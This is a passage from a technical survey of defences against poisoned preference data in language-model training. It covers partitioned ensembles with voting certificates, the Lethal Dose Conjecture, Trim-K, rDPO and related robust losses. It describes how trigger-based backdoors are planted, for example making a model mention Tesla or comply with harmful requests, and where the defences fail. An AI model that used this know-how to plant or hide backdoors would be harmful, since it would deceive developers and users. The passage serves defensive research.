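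A model that has changed less during training has had less chance to learn either the backdoor or the honest preferences. The amount of change seems to matter, since Souly and colleagues found that their models needed more poisoned examples at lower learning rates. They suspect that a model has to take a certain number of steps on poisoned data before it learns an attack. In the extreme case, a starting model with no preference training would have an attack success rate of about zero and would appear perfectly protected, although it had learned nothing from the annotators.

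Voting can also suppress a planted behavior even if splitting the data doesn't weaken it. Suppose each of 20 base models has a 30% chance of choosing "Tesla" as the next word and otherwise chooses "the". If they sample independently, "Tesla" gets a majority only 1.7% of the time. Sampling 20 votes from one poisoned model with the same 30% chance would have the same effect without partitioning the data.

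The ensemble also did much better at a temperature of 0.25, where sampling is much less random, so this can't be the whole explanation. The single OLMo model had a success rate of 34.2% for Tesla at that temperature, against 2.75% for the ensemble. For many prompts, "Tesla" must have been the single model's most likely next word at some point in the answer, and extra votes from the same model would only have confirmed it. The base models must therefore have been less likely to mention Tesla, or likely to mention it at different points. A name can fit into an answer at many points, and it wins a vote only if enough models choose it at the same point.

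Ghitu and Wicker don't report the attack success rate of a single base model, which would help separate these explanations. If one base model mentioned Tesla about 3% of the time, the protection would come from the smaller shard or the shorter training, whereas if it did so 30% of the time, the protection would come from the vote. Training one model on the whole poisoned dataset for only 250 steps, and another on one shard for 5,000, would separate the effect of shard size from that of training length. Without these tests, a developer who trains the base models for longer to make them more useful can't be sure that the ensemble will still resist the attack.

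Ghitu and Wicker also don't report how helpful or harmless the ensemble's answers were. They found that training on small shards made the models more likely to give stock refusals, which don't mention Starbucks. Some of the measured protection could therefore come from useless answers. A fair test would compare the ensemble with a single model that had learned the honest preferences equally well.

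### Nine changes or 16,000

The ensemble withstood an attack almost 1,800 times the largest size it could certify. Part of this gap arises because the theorem assumes that one poisoned pair is enough to control a base model, when it probably takes hundreds or more. The rest arises because the certificate covers every possible attack within its budget, while the experiment tested one attack, developed against ordinary models, with a single trigger, four targets and one amount of poison. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the ensemble would resist a different attack of the same size, or even a much smaller one.

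Nobody appears to have tested poisoned preference data designed by an attacker who knows about the vote. Wang and Feizi expect that attackers could design poison to avoid overfitting, and their larger square shows that a trigger may only need to be easy to learn. The attacker's goal probably matters too. Making an ensemble mention a company is relatively hard, because the base models have to insert the name at the same point. Making it comply with harmful requests could be easier, since many compliant answers start with the same word, such as "Sure", and the corrupted models would all vote for the same first token. Rando and Tramèr's universal backdoor has this kind of goal, so it would be a harder test for a partitioned ensemble than the one it has passed.

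## What splitting costs in data, accuracy and computing

Adding shards raises the highest possible radius, but it also gives each base model less training data. That is why plain DPA's median radius on CIFAR-10 fell when Levine and Feizi increased the number of shards from 50 to 250. The number of shards a defender can use depends on how few examples a base model needs.

### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

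Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, proposed a limit that applies to every defense, whether or not it splits the data. Let $n$ be the smallest number of clean examples from which the best training method gets a particular input right with some fixed probability, such as 90%. In a dataset of $N$ examples, the number of poisoned examples that any defense can tolerate on that input is then at most

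$$r_{\max}=\Theta\!\left(\frac{N}{n}\right)$$

where $\Theta$ means "up to a constant factor". If a task takes 500 examples to learn, a dataset of 100,000 can tolerate on the order of 200 poisoned ones. The attacker knows how the clean data is distributed and may both insert and delete examples.

If an attacker poisons one example in every $n$, a random sample of $n$ examples contains one poisoned example on average. A learner that needs $n$ examples therefore can't count on getting a clean sample.

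A more general argument starts from two possible worlds, one where people prefer detergent for wool rugs and one where they prefer bleach. Let $\delta$ be the total variation distance between the data from the two worlds, which is the smallest share of examples that would have to differ. Wang and colleagues prove that a learner needs a number of clean examples at least proportional to $1/\delta$ to tell the worlds apart. They also prove that an attacker can make data from one world look exactly like data from the other by changing $\delta N$ examples on average. As the worlds become more alike, the learner therefore needs more examples and the attacker has to change fewer.

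They worked through three simplified tasks:

- The learner already knows which inputs belong together and only has to match $c$ groups to $c$ labels. This takes on the order of $c$ clean examples, and poisoning about $1/c$ of the dataset defeats any method.
- The $m$ inputs have nothing in common, so the learner has to memorize each one. It needs on the order of $m$ examples, and poisoning about $1/m$ of the dataset is enough.
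- Each of $c$ classes is a round cloud of points with a normal distribution. The learner needs at least on the order of $c/\Delta$ examples, and the attacker needs a share of about $\Delta/c$. $\Delta$ is small when the input lies almost equally close to two clouds.

The proofs cover only learners that meet a condition on how they depend on the training data. In the matching task, for example, swapping two labels throughout the dataset must also swap them in the learner's predictions. A pretrained language model may not meet this condition, because it may rank detergent above bleach before training on any comparisons.

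If the conjecture is true, partitioning is close to the best possible defense. Suppose the defender gives each shard $n$ examples, which makes $N/n$ shards, and the winning label leads the runner-up by a share $\gamma$ of the votes. DPA's radius is half the lead, or

$$\rho \approx \frac{\gamma}{2}\cdot\frac{N}{n}$$

This has the same form as the limit, so another defense could do better only by a constant factor, though that factor may matter in practice. With a lead of 30% of the votes, the radius is 0.15 times $N/n$.

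The remaining way to improve the defense is to find base models that learn from less data. Wang and colleagues did this for images by training on automatically altered copies of each photo. On CIFAR-10, the base models then needed half as much data for the same accuracy, so the defender could use twice as many shards, and the ensemble withstood roughly twice as many changes. On traffic signs, the base models needed a quarter to a third of the data, and the ensemble withstood more than three times as many changes.

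### How many shards the data can support

Wang and Feizi turned this into a working rule that the number of shards should not exceed the data-to-complexity ratio. This ratio is the size of the dataset divided by the number of examples a base model needs to reach the desired accuracy. A developer can estimate it by training single models on smaller and smaller fractions of the data, which takes much less computing than training an ensemble for each candidate number of shards.

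In theory, a vote among many weak models can be accurate if they make different mistakes. Wang and Feizi tested how much voting helps on 1.28 million ImageNet photos, reduced to 64 by 64 pixels and divided into 1,000 classes. Top-1 accuracy is the share of photos for which the first guess is correct, and top-100 accuracy is the share for which any of the first 100 guesses is correct.

| Shards | Ensemble, top-1 | One base model, top-1 | Ensemble, top-100 | One base model, top-100 |
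|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 52.53% | 52.53% | 97.03% | 97.03% |
| 3 | 35.92% | 32.88% | 92.70% | 90.92% |
| 7 | 25.96% | 18.56% | 88.72% | 81.20% |
| 16 | 18.29% | 10.93% | 83.17% | 72.27% |

Three shards can certify a prediction against at most one inserted image, and using them lowered top-1 accuracy by almost 17 points. Voting recovered only a small part of the accuracy the base models had lost. Accuracy fell much less on the easier top-100 task, by about 4 points with three shards and 14 with sixteen.

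The base models were also narrower than the single network, to save computing, but this explains little of the drop in accuracy. With four shards, each base model was half as wide as the single network, and the ensemble reached 32.06%. One network of that same reduced width reached 50.72% when it trained on all the images.

Choosing between two responses is a much coarser task than choosing among 1,000 classes, which should help a partitioned ensemble. But preference labels are far noisier than photo labels.

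### What disagreement does to the radius

Suppose a share $p$ of the $k$ base models votes for the winning response. The other response gets $(1-p)k$ votes, and half the lead is

$$\rho \approx \frac{pk-(1-p)k}{2}=k\left(p-\tfrac12\right)$$

With 100 shards, a 65% majority withstands 15 label flips and a 75% majority withstands 25, or one fewer in each case if the other response wins ties. Withstanding 90 flips takes 181 shards if they all agree, about 360 if 75% agree, and about 600 if 65% agree.

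Annotator disagreement lowers $p$ because each shard contains a different sample of opinions. Noisy labels also make models disagree even when they all train on the same data. In Coste and colleagues' experiments, the variance among five reward models was much higher from the start of policy training when a quarter of the labels were wrong. Models trained on separate shards would also differ because their data differ.

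The typical value of $p$ isn't known for preference data split into 100 shards, but the average $p$ is at least the average accuracy of the base reward models. This is because the winner of each test comparison has at least as many votes as the response the annotator preferred. The average $p$ can also be much higher than the accuracy. If all the models vote for detergent and 30% of annotators prefer bleach, the accuracy is 70% but $p$ is 100%.

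Coste and colleagues' reward models reached 60–75% accuracy on held-out comparisons. For UltraFeedback, a large public dataset labeled by GPT-4, *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) cites 66–71% accuracy for the dataset's own reward model and human agreement of only 59–68%. With 100 shards, base models that average 66% accuracy would give an average radius of at least 16. But those reward models were trained on whole datasets, and a model trained on a hundredth of the data would be less accurate.

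Larger shards let each base model average out label noise, but the vote also averages it out, with less loss of robustness. Suppose 10,000 people judge the same two rug responses and 55% choose detergent. If the developer counts their judgments directly, an attacker has to flip 500 to produce a tie. A random sample needs about 270 judgments to have a 95% chance of showing the right majority, so 10,000 judgments make 37 shards of that size. If 95% of those shards vote for detergent, the radius is only about 16.

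This example is a problem for the Lethal Dose Conjecture, because $N/n$ is 37 and the simple count withstands hundreds of flips. A constant factor can't explain the gap, because it grows as opinion becomes more evenly divided. At 51%, the count withstands about 100 flips, but 95% confidence requires about 6,800 judgments, so $N/n$ is only 1.5. The conjectured limit therefore appears too low for noisy labels. This doesn't affect Wang and colleagues' theorems on telling two worlds apart.

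What matters for the radius is how much better than chance a base model is, relative to the amount of data it uses. With $s$ comparisons per shard and $N/s$ shards, the estimate becomes

$$\rho \approx N\cdot\frac{p(s)-\frac12}{s}$$

Halving the size of each shard raises the radius unless it also at least halves the base models' lead over chance. Shards of a single judgment worked in the rug example because every judgment answered the same question. In a real dataset, a model trained on one comparison about rugs learns nothing about medical advice, so below some shard size, splitting further no longer helps.

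### How much a base model learns from fewer comparisons

The accuracy of reward models grows slowly with the amount of data. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) fitted a formula to Anthropic's comparisons about helpfulness, for a model with $P$ parameters and $D$ comparisons:

$$\text{accuracy}\approx 0.72+0.007\log\frac{P}{10^{11}}+0.015\log\frac{D}{80{,}000}$$

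The next table applies it to 80,000 comparisons and base models of 100 billion parameters, assuming natural logarithms. The last column is the lower bound on the average radius, in label flips.

| Shards | Comparisons per shard | Base model accuracy | Average radius, at least |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 80,000 | 72.0% | none |
| 20 | 4,000 | 67.5% | 3.5 |
| 100 | 800 | 65.1% | 15 |
| 500 | 160 | 62.7% | 63 |

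By this estimate, splitting the data into 500 shards lowers each base model's accuracy by about nine points, and each added shard still increases the radius. The bottom row applies the formula to very small datasets, where it may not hold. The fit was also less predictable when the data included people's attempts to provoke harmful answers, which are the comparisons that would matter most for a safety guarantee.

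Base models can agree closely without having learned much, as with the stock refusals in generated text. If 160 comparisons barely change the starting model, all 500 copies will mostly repeat its existing preferences. A developer choosing the number of shards should therefore check that the base models predict human preferences better than the starting model does.

Accuracy is only a means to better responses, and these also improve slowly with more data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived how much reward a policy can gain over its starting point from $M$ comparisons, with a limit of $K$ on its KL divergence from the starting model:

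$$\text{gain}\;\propto\;\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\;K\}}$$

The $\log M$ comes from picking the best response among those compared. A set of $M$ comparisons covers at most $2M$ responses. If their rewards follow a normal distribution, the best of $2M$ is roughly $\sqrt{2\log 2M}$ standard deviations above the average, so each doubling of the data adds less than the one before.

In tests of the formula, a 70-billion-parameter reward model replaced human annotators. Smaller reward models were trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons that it had labeled, and each then picked the best of up to 8,192 responses. The formula explained 97–99% of the variation in the highest reward achieved, and about 95% when random noise flipped a third of the labels.

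The formula implies that a reward model trained on a twentieth of the 300,000 comparisons keeps about 87% of the gain, and one trained on a hundredth keeps about 80%. The actual loss may differ, because the fitted curve also has a constant term. Aouad and colleagues suspect that it takes more comparisons for the pattern to become clear when labels are noisy, which would hurt small shards most.

The formula also implies that a developer should optimize less hard against a reward model trained on less data. In best-of-$n$ sampling, $K$ grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates, so a base model trained on a twentieth of the comparisons supports about a twentieth as many candidates. A vote among base models may support more candidates, but nobody appears to have measured this.

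### Learning from fewer comparisons

Pretraining on other preference data can reduce the number of comparisons a base model needs. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on 15 million pairs of answers from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, using visitors' votes as labels. They then fine-tuned the models on datasets of about 7,000, 100,000 and 800,000 comparisons. Pretraining generally helped most with the smallest dataset.

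On a test of spotting well-written but wrong answers, a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on 7,000 comparisons scored 78.9% without the forum data and 86.6% with it. Fine-tuning on 800,000 comparisons without the forum data gave only 83.4%. A developer who uses the forum data might therefore be able to split 800,000 comparisons into more than 100 shards without losing this ability.

The improvement was much smaller on the choices of ordinary chatbot users. Accuracy with 7,000 comparisons rose from 63.3% to 64.9%, while 800,000 comparisons without forum data gave 66.2%. Pretraining seems to teach a model to recognize wrong answers more readily than to predict what people like. Every base model also shares the forum data, so the certificate doesn't cover an attacker who manipulated the votes on StackExchange.

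Choosing better pairs to label can also reduce the number of labels needed. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) generates responses with 30 language models, predicts their quality, and selects two that probably differ a lot for labeling. A large language model supplied the labels. The resulting datasets matched or beat those from earlier methods with as few as a sixth of the labels, both for DPO and for reward models.

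A partitioned ensemble can't use this pipeline unchanged. Every new batch of labels retrains the model that selects the next pairs, so one poisoned label can change which pairs end up in every shard. The developer would have to run a separate selection process for each shard, with less data to guide it, or use a rule that ignores the labels. Melikidze and colleagues tested one such rule, which always pairs a response from a small model with one from a much larger model of the same family, but it worked well only for DPO.

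Filtering is easier to combine with a certificate. *When Data is the Algorithm* reports that removing pairs whose labels conflicted with an independently trained reward model improved DPO on almost all benchmarks, for both a Llama and a Qwen model. If the filter is fixed in advance and evaluates each pair separately, a poisoned pair still reaches only one shard.

### Training and running the ensemble

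Splitting the data doesn't have to make training take more computing. Each example trains only one base model, so one pass through all the shards processes as many examples as one pass through the whole dataset. Ghitu and Wicker trained all 500 of their tool-calling models in less than two hours on one GPU. They fine-tuned with LoRA, which keeps the starting model's weights fixed and trains a small set of additional weights, called an adapter, for each shard.

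The extra computing comes from running the ensemble, because every base model has to process every request. On one GPU, a tool call took 0.3 seconds with the original model and 150 seconds with 500 shards. Five hundred GPUs in parallel could bring the delay back to 0.3 seconds, but each request would still need about 500 times as much computing.

Adapting only the last three of the model's 16 layers made the ensemble up to 5.9 times faster. The first 13 layers are then identical in all the models, so the computer can run them once and share the result. This reduces the work from 8,000 layer computations to 1,513 and would account for most of the speedup. But the ensemble called the right tool 54% of the time, down from 67% when all layers were adapted. The original model did so 40% of the time. The median radius also fell, so the ensemble was less robust.

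Smaller base models are another option. The computing in most layers grows with the square of the layer's width, so Wang and Feizi divided the width by $\sqrt{k}$ to keep the total roughly constant. With 16 shards, training took 2.9 hours instead of 5.3, but classifying 50,000 images took 78 seconds instead of 14 because some parts of the network don't shrink as fast.

Language models are harder to shrink because each base model starts from an expensive pretrained one, so a developer would have to choose a smaller pretrained model. A model with a twentieth of the parameters loses about two points of accuracy, according to the formula for Anthropic's comparisons. Splitting the data into 20 shards loses another 4.5 points, so a base model's accuracy would fall from 72% to about 65%.

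An ensemble of reward models takes less computing to run than an ensemble of language models that generates text by voting on each token. Reward models score finished responses, so they don't have to synchronize at every token. Twenty reward models scoring 16 candidates perform 320 separate evaluations, which can all run at once.

The main reason to train an ensemble this large is the guarantee, since better responses alone wouldn't justify it. Coste and colleagues found that adding reward models to an ordinary ensemble brought little improvement beyond four or five, and five shards can certify at most two changes. Exact flip counts like EnsembleCert's could reduce the number of shards needed, but they aren't available for fully fine-tuned language models.

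### Turning the ensemble back into one model

A developer could avoid most of the computing needed to run the ensemble by distilling it, which means training one new model to imitate its answers. This loses the certificate, as training a policy on the ensemble's labels does, because the guarantee would hold only if the attack changed none of the answers used for training.

If each of 100 base models independently has a 65% chance of voting for the better response, that response would get 51 votes or fewer in about 28 of 10,000 pairs. An attacker who corrupts one or two base models could therefore change some of the training labels. The distilled model might still resist many attacks, and a developer could test whether it does.

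Merging avoids the extra training by averaging the base models' weights. Ghitu and Wicker mention it only as a heuristic defense. With 20 models, a corrupted one contributes a twentieth of the average, which may weaken a backdoor. But the corrupted model can still affect every weight in the merged model, and it can dominate the average if its own weights are large enough. Taking the median of each weight instead would keep the merged weights within the range of the uncorrupted models' values, but small shifts in billions of weights can still combine to change an answer.

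A simple kind of reward model is an exception. Suppose all the base models share the same fixed features $\psi$, and each learns only a list of weights $w_i$ whose length $\lVert w_i\rVert$ the developer caps at $B$. Corrupting one of $k$ models can then move the averaged weights by at most $2B/k$. The merged model's preference for response $y_1$ over $y_2$ withstands $r$ corrupted shards if its reward lead is greater than

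$$\frac{2Br}{k}\,\big\lVert \psi(x,y_1)-\psi(x,y_2)\big\rVert$$

This keeps a certificate at the cost of running one model, but it rules out fine-tuning the language model that supplies the features.

With full fine-tuning, a developer could use a distilled model to write answers and the partitioned reward models to check them. Each reward model would vote between the answer and a fixed refusal. If the vote has a large enough radius, an ensemble trained on clean data would have made the same choice for that answer, even if poisoning influenced the model that wrote it. An attacker would then need the distilled model to produce a harmful answer that the clean ensemble would also have chosen over the refusal.

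## Robust preference training without splitting the data

A developer can avoid the extra data and computing that partitioning requires by training one model on all the comparisons and changing the training rule so that bad comparisons do less harm. Several such methods come with proofs, but most of the proofs limit an average error or the distance between two policies, whereas a voting certificate guarantees that a particular answer will not change under a limited amount of poisoning.

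### Trimming the riskiest comparisons

Yang, Xu and Lai earlier showed how an attacker can choose which labels to flip. In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, they use the same mathematics for a defense. They again study log-linear DPO, which learns only the weights $\theta$ for fixed features $\psi$ and gives each response a probability proportional to $e^{\theta\cdot\psi(x,y)}$.

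As in their work on attacks, a flip shifts the gradient by the same vector throughout training, because an honest pair and its flipped version pull the weights in opposite directions with strengths that always add up to 1. The size of the shift is the pair's score:

$$s_i=\beta\,\lVert \psi(x,y_w)-\psi(x,y_l)\rVert$$

The defender can compute this score before training, even from poisoned data, because swapping two responses doesn't change the distance between them. Trim-K removes the $K$ pairs with the highest scores, whether or not they were flipped, and runs ordinary DPO on the rest. $K$ is the largest number of flips the defender expects. Soft-Trim-K keeps every pair but gives the top $K$ less weight, and the highest-scoring pair gets the least.

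Scoring and sorting the pairs takes little computation, and only one model has to run afterwards. But a high-scoring pair can also teach the model a lot if its label isn't poisoned. A pair that compares the detergent answer with the bleach answer probably scores higher than one that compares two wordings of the detergent answer, so Trim-K would drop the more useful pair first.

### What the bound covers

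Let $s_{(1)}\ge s_{(2)}\ge\dots$ be the scores of all $N$ pairs in descending order. Yang and colleagues prove that the gradient of Trim-K on the flipped data differs from the gradient of ordinary DPO on the full clean data by at most

$$\Delta=\frac{K s_{(K+1)}+\sum_{j=1}^{K}s_{(j)}}{N}+\frac{K s_{(K+1)}}{N-K}$$

The first term covers the honest information that trimming throws away, and the second covers the flips it misses. The final weights are then at most $\Delta/\mu$ from those of clean DPO, where $\mu$ measures the curvature of the loss. For every prompt, the KL divergence between the two policies is at most $\tfrac12(\Delta/\mu)^2$.

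The proof assumes a log-linear policy, an attacker who only flips labels, and a $K$ at least as large as the true number of flips. It also assumes that training stays within a fixed distance of the starting weights. Farther out, the loss can become almost flat, so even a small constant push could move the weights a long way.

The bound doesn't show that trimming helps, because without any defense the same reasoning gives a smaller limit on the gradient difference, $\sum_{j\le K}s_{(j)}/N$. Suppose the 100 riskiest of 10,000 pairs each score 1.5 and the next one scores 0.5. The limit is 0.015 for ordinary DPO and 0.025 for Trim-K. Trimming reduces the attacker's contribution to 0.005, but the lost information may add 0.020. It adds less if the removed pairs carry the same information as the rest, though the defender can't check this without clean labels.

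### Results with up to 30% of labels flipped

In their main experiment, Yang and colleagues used 160,000 comparisons from SHP, a public dataset derived from Reddit, and flipped the preference labels on 48,000 of them. A small frozen language model supplied 384 features, so training fit only 384 weights. They measured the average KL divergence from the clean DPO policy over 100 candidate responses to each of 5,000 new prompts.

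Lower numbers in the table are better. The top-score attack flips the pairs with the highest scores. The targeted attack chooses flips that push the policy in the opposite direction from clean training. The "penalty" is an added term, $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta_{\mathrm{ref}}\rVert^2$ with $\lambda=0.001$, that grows as the weights move away from their starting values.

| Method | No attack ($K=0$) | Random flips | Top-score attack | Targeted attack |
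|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| DPO with penalty | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Trim-K with penalty | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Soft-Trim-K | 0 | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
| Soft-Trim-K with penalty | 0.069 | 0.089 | 0.093 | 0.123 |

Trim-K works very well when the pairs it removes are exactly those the attacker flipped. The remaining 0.018 comes from the lost data, since Trim-K with the same $K$ gave the same result on clean data. The targeted attack is harder to stop because only 42% of its flips were among the top-scoring pairs. Removing 30% of the data lowered the share of flipped labels only from 30% to 25%, and the policy ended up farther from the clean one than with no defense.

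Against the targeted attack, the penalty produced most of the improvement, cutting the divergence from 0.289 to 0.130. Trimming lowered it further to 0.118. The distances between the weights are less encouraging. The attack's target was the clean weights mirrored through the starting weights. It was 40.3 from the clean weights, so the starting weights were about 20.2 from them. Trim-K with the penalty finished 21.2 from the clean weights, so by this measure the defended model was no closer to the clean one than a model with no DPO training.

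Smaller experiments used 6,000 comparisons each from SHP, HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback and measured the divergence over the two responses in each test pair. With 30% of the labels flipped by the targeted attack, Trim-K with the penalty reduced the divergence from 0.110 to 0.039 on SHP, from 0.120 to 0.071 on HH-RLHF and from 0.071 to 0.030 on UltraFeedback. The penalty alone did almost as well, at 0.043, 0.072 and 0.032. With 5% flipped, which is closer to most published attacks, the defense did more harm than the attack, raising the divergence on HH-RLHF from 0.015 to 0.039.

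Choosing $K$ is also difficult. Yang and colleagues flipped 20% of the labels and picked the $K$ that brought the policy closest to the clean one on held-out pairs. A real defender could not make that comparison. Across hard and soft trimming without the penalty, they chose $K = 0$ in 16 of 18 runs.

In a full language model, the effect of a flip changes as the model trains, so the proof no longer applies. Yang and colleagues tested a small nonlinear network on top of frozen features. With 30% of the labels flipped, the divergence was 0.213 for ordinary DPO, 0.141 with the penalty, and 0.115 with both the penalty and trimming. Recomputing the scores every 500 steps lowered it further, to 0.106.

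### Losses that allow for wrong labels

Noise-aware DPO, or rDPO, assumes that every label has the same known chance $\epsilon$ of being wrong, independently of the others. If $\ell(z)$ is the DPO loss for a pair and $\ell(-z)$ is the loss with its label swapped, rDPO uses

$$\frac{(1-\epsilon)\,\ell(z)-\epsilon\,\ell(-z)}{1-2\epsilon}$$

Averaged over random flips, this loss equals the clean loss. In Yang and colleagues' SHP experiment, rDPO with the correct $\epsilon$ of 0.3 had a divergence of 0.010 under random flips, the best result of any method. Under the targeted attack it reached 1.079, nearly four times as high as with no defense. A likely reason is that rDPO's formula makes each flip shift the gradient by $1/(1-2\epsilon)=2.5$ times as much as in ordinary DPO. Random flips still largely cancel out, but a coordinated attack becomes stronger.

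Dr.DPO gives less weight to pairs with a high loss, on the theory that wrong labels are hard to fit. It reached 1.066 under the targeted attack. Once a model has learned enough coordinated flipped labels, the honest pairs can become the hard ones to fit, and Dr.DPO then gives them less weight.

Distributionally robust DPO optimizes for the worst data distribution within a chosen distance of the observed one. Two versions, WDPO and KLDPO, had the lowest divergences from clean DPO under the targeted attack, at 0.103 and 0.107. But their divergences were almost as high with no attack, at 0.096 and 0.089.

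Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, guard only against uncertainty in the labels, which adds almost no computation. If a share $q$ of annotators prefers a response, their method allows the true share to differ by up to $\sqrt{\rho\,q(1-q)}$, where $\rho$ sets the amount of caution. Suppose seven of ten annotators prefer detergent and $\rho=0.1$. A model that already favors detergent then trains as if only about 56% of annotators preferred it. Ordinary preference pairs have only one label each, so $q$ is 0 or 1, the allowance is zero, and the method becomes ordinary DPO. It protects such pairs only if the developer first softens the labels, for example by treating each one as 95% certain.

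*TPO* (Jian and Yang, 2026) hedges against changes in the mix of user groups, the prompts and the labels. It assumes that each label has at most a probability $\rho$ of being wrong, so the loss stops pushing the model's confidence above $1-\rho$. This assumption doesn't cover an attacker, because an attacker reverses some labels completely instead of making every label slightly doubtful.

They also tested flipped labels on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and measured its accuracy on clean test pairs. Every method became less accurate as flips increased. rDPO did best against random flips. When the attacker flipped the pairs with the largest reward gaps, Dr.DPO did well at low poisoning rates and TPO did best at higher ones. The attacks had no trigger, so the results don't show whether any of the methods stops a backdoor. Jian and Yang's theorem describes how quickly training approaches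 its own ideal solution as the dataset grows, but doesn't limit the damage from flipped labels.

### Edited texts and attackers who adapt

*Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2024) assumes an attacker who can inspect the dataset and then rewrite a share $\varepsilon$ of the comparisons, including the texts. The method fits a reward model to the fraction $1-\varepsilon$ of pairs that the model explains best, alternating between choosing the pairs and refitting the model. A reinforcement learning algorithm that tolerates corrupted data then finds the policy. Unlike Trim-K, which removes pairs according to the harm they could do, this method drops the pairs that fit worst, which may include honest minority opinions.

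Mandal and colleagues' theorems bound how far the trained policy's expected reward can fall below the best policy's. If the comparisons cover every direction of the features well, the bound is nearly proportional to $\varepsilon$. Under weaker assumptions about coverage, it grows with $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ or $\varepsilon^{1/4}$. With $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, a hundredfold drop in poisoning lowers the bound only tenfold. The proofs also assume that the rewards and the environment are linear in known features. They tested the method only in a simulated grid world.

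A developer who keeps updating a model on user feedback may face an attacker who watches the model and adapts. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* assumes that each new item has a probability $\epsilon$ of coming from the attacker, who chooses it after seeing the current weights $\theta$. Let $\ell(\theta)$ be the damage at those weights, $z$ the attacker's item and $\theta'$ the weights after the next update. Any suitable function $\lambda$ of the weights then gives an upper limit on the long-run average damage:

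$$\text{average damage}\;\le\;\max_{\theta,\,z}\Big\{\ell(\theta)+\mathbb{E}[\lambda(\theta')]-\lambda(\theta)\Big\}$$

One can think of $\lambda$ as damage that the attacker has prepared but not yet caused. Over many updates, its changes add up to the difference between its last and first values, which hardly affects a long average. It is difficult to find a $\lambda$ that makes the limit low. Bose and colleagues, who developed the method, did this for linear models. In image-classification tests with 1% to 5% of the items poisoned, none of their three attacks exceeded the limit.

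This guarantee can hold indefinitely because it covers a rate of poisoning. A voting certificate covers a fixed number of changes, which an attacker who supplies 1% of all feedback will eventually exceed. The poisoned items can arrive at any time under a voting certificate, but all the other data must stay the same. That condition may fail when users rate responses from the latest model, because one poisoned item can change what later users see. The online certificate doesn't solve this problem, since it assumes that honest feedback always comes from the same distribution.

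### How a small average change can contain a backdoor

Suppose that on prompts containing a trigger, a clean policy gives a harmful response 0.1% of the time and a poisoned policy does so 99% of the time. The KL divergence on those prompts is about 4.6. If one prompt in 10,000 contains the trigger and the policies agree on all the others, the average divergence is 0.00046. A backdoor that works almost every time can therefore produce an average divergence about a fortieth of Trim-K's best result against an attack.

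The same backdoor can have little effect on the average reward. If the harmful response loses 10 points of reward, the average loss over all prompts is 0.001. The online certificate could measure damage on triggered prompts alone, but the developer would have to know the trigger in advance.

The theorem for Trim-K covers every prompt, so it could in principle rule out a backdoor. If it showed that the weights were within 0.2 of the clean ones, the KL divergence would be at most 0.02 on any prompt. By Pinsker's inequality, no response's probability could change by more than 10 percentage points. A response that led all others by more than 20 points would therefore remain the most likely, which would certify that answer.

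The actual distances are much larger. In the top-score attack on SHP, Trim-K's weights finished 8.25 from the clean ones. The theorem's limit on the distance can't be lower than that, so its limit on the KL divergence is at least 34. A divergence of 4.6 was enough for the backdoor. A vote with a radius of 4 on a triggered prompt guarantees that four changes won't change the answer, however rare the trigger is, but the guarantee doesn't cover the 48,000 flips in Yang and colleagues' experiment.

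### Robust training inside each shard

A developer can combine the two approaches, because partitioning puts few restrictions on how each base model learns. Any of these methods could train the base models if the training is deterministic and each model's settings, such as $K$ and $\epsilon$, depend on no data outside that model's shard. The voting certificate then applies unchanged.

rDPO may be better suited to a shard than to a whole dataset. If it reduces the effect of random disagreement among annotators, the base models should agree more often, which would raise the certified radius. Its weakness against coordinated flips matters less here, because the certificate already assumes that a poisoned shard has lost its vote. But the correction also amplifies chance variation, which could cancel the benefit in small shards.

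Trim-K could also strengthen the certificate itself if we could prove how many flipped labels each base model withstands, as EnsembleCert does for very wide networks. This means comparing Trim-K on clean labels with Trim-K on flipped ones. Both remove the same pairs, so the information lost with those pairs cancels out of the bound, leaving only the effect of the flips that Trim-K misses.

Suppose a shard has 1,000 comparisons, Trim-K removes ten, and the highest remaining score is 0.5 with $\beta=1$. With a penalty of $\lambda=0.1$, two flips can move the weights by at most

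$$\frac{2\times 0.5}{990\times 0.1}\approx 0.01$$

The features of two responses are at most 2 apart, so one response's lead over the other changes by at most about 0.02. An attacker therefore needs at least three flips to change the vote of any base model with a larger lead. In the earlier vote of 14 to 6, the attacker has to change five votes, so the radius would rise from 4 flips to 14 if all the detergent models had such leads.

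This penalty is 100 times the one in Yang and colleagues' experiments, so the base models would learn less from their comparisons. With the original penalty of 0.001, two flips could change a lead by about 2, and many votes would no longer qualify. The calculation also requires frozen features that the attacker can't influence, so it doesn't apply to fine-tuning the whole language model on the comparisons.
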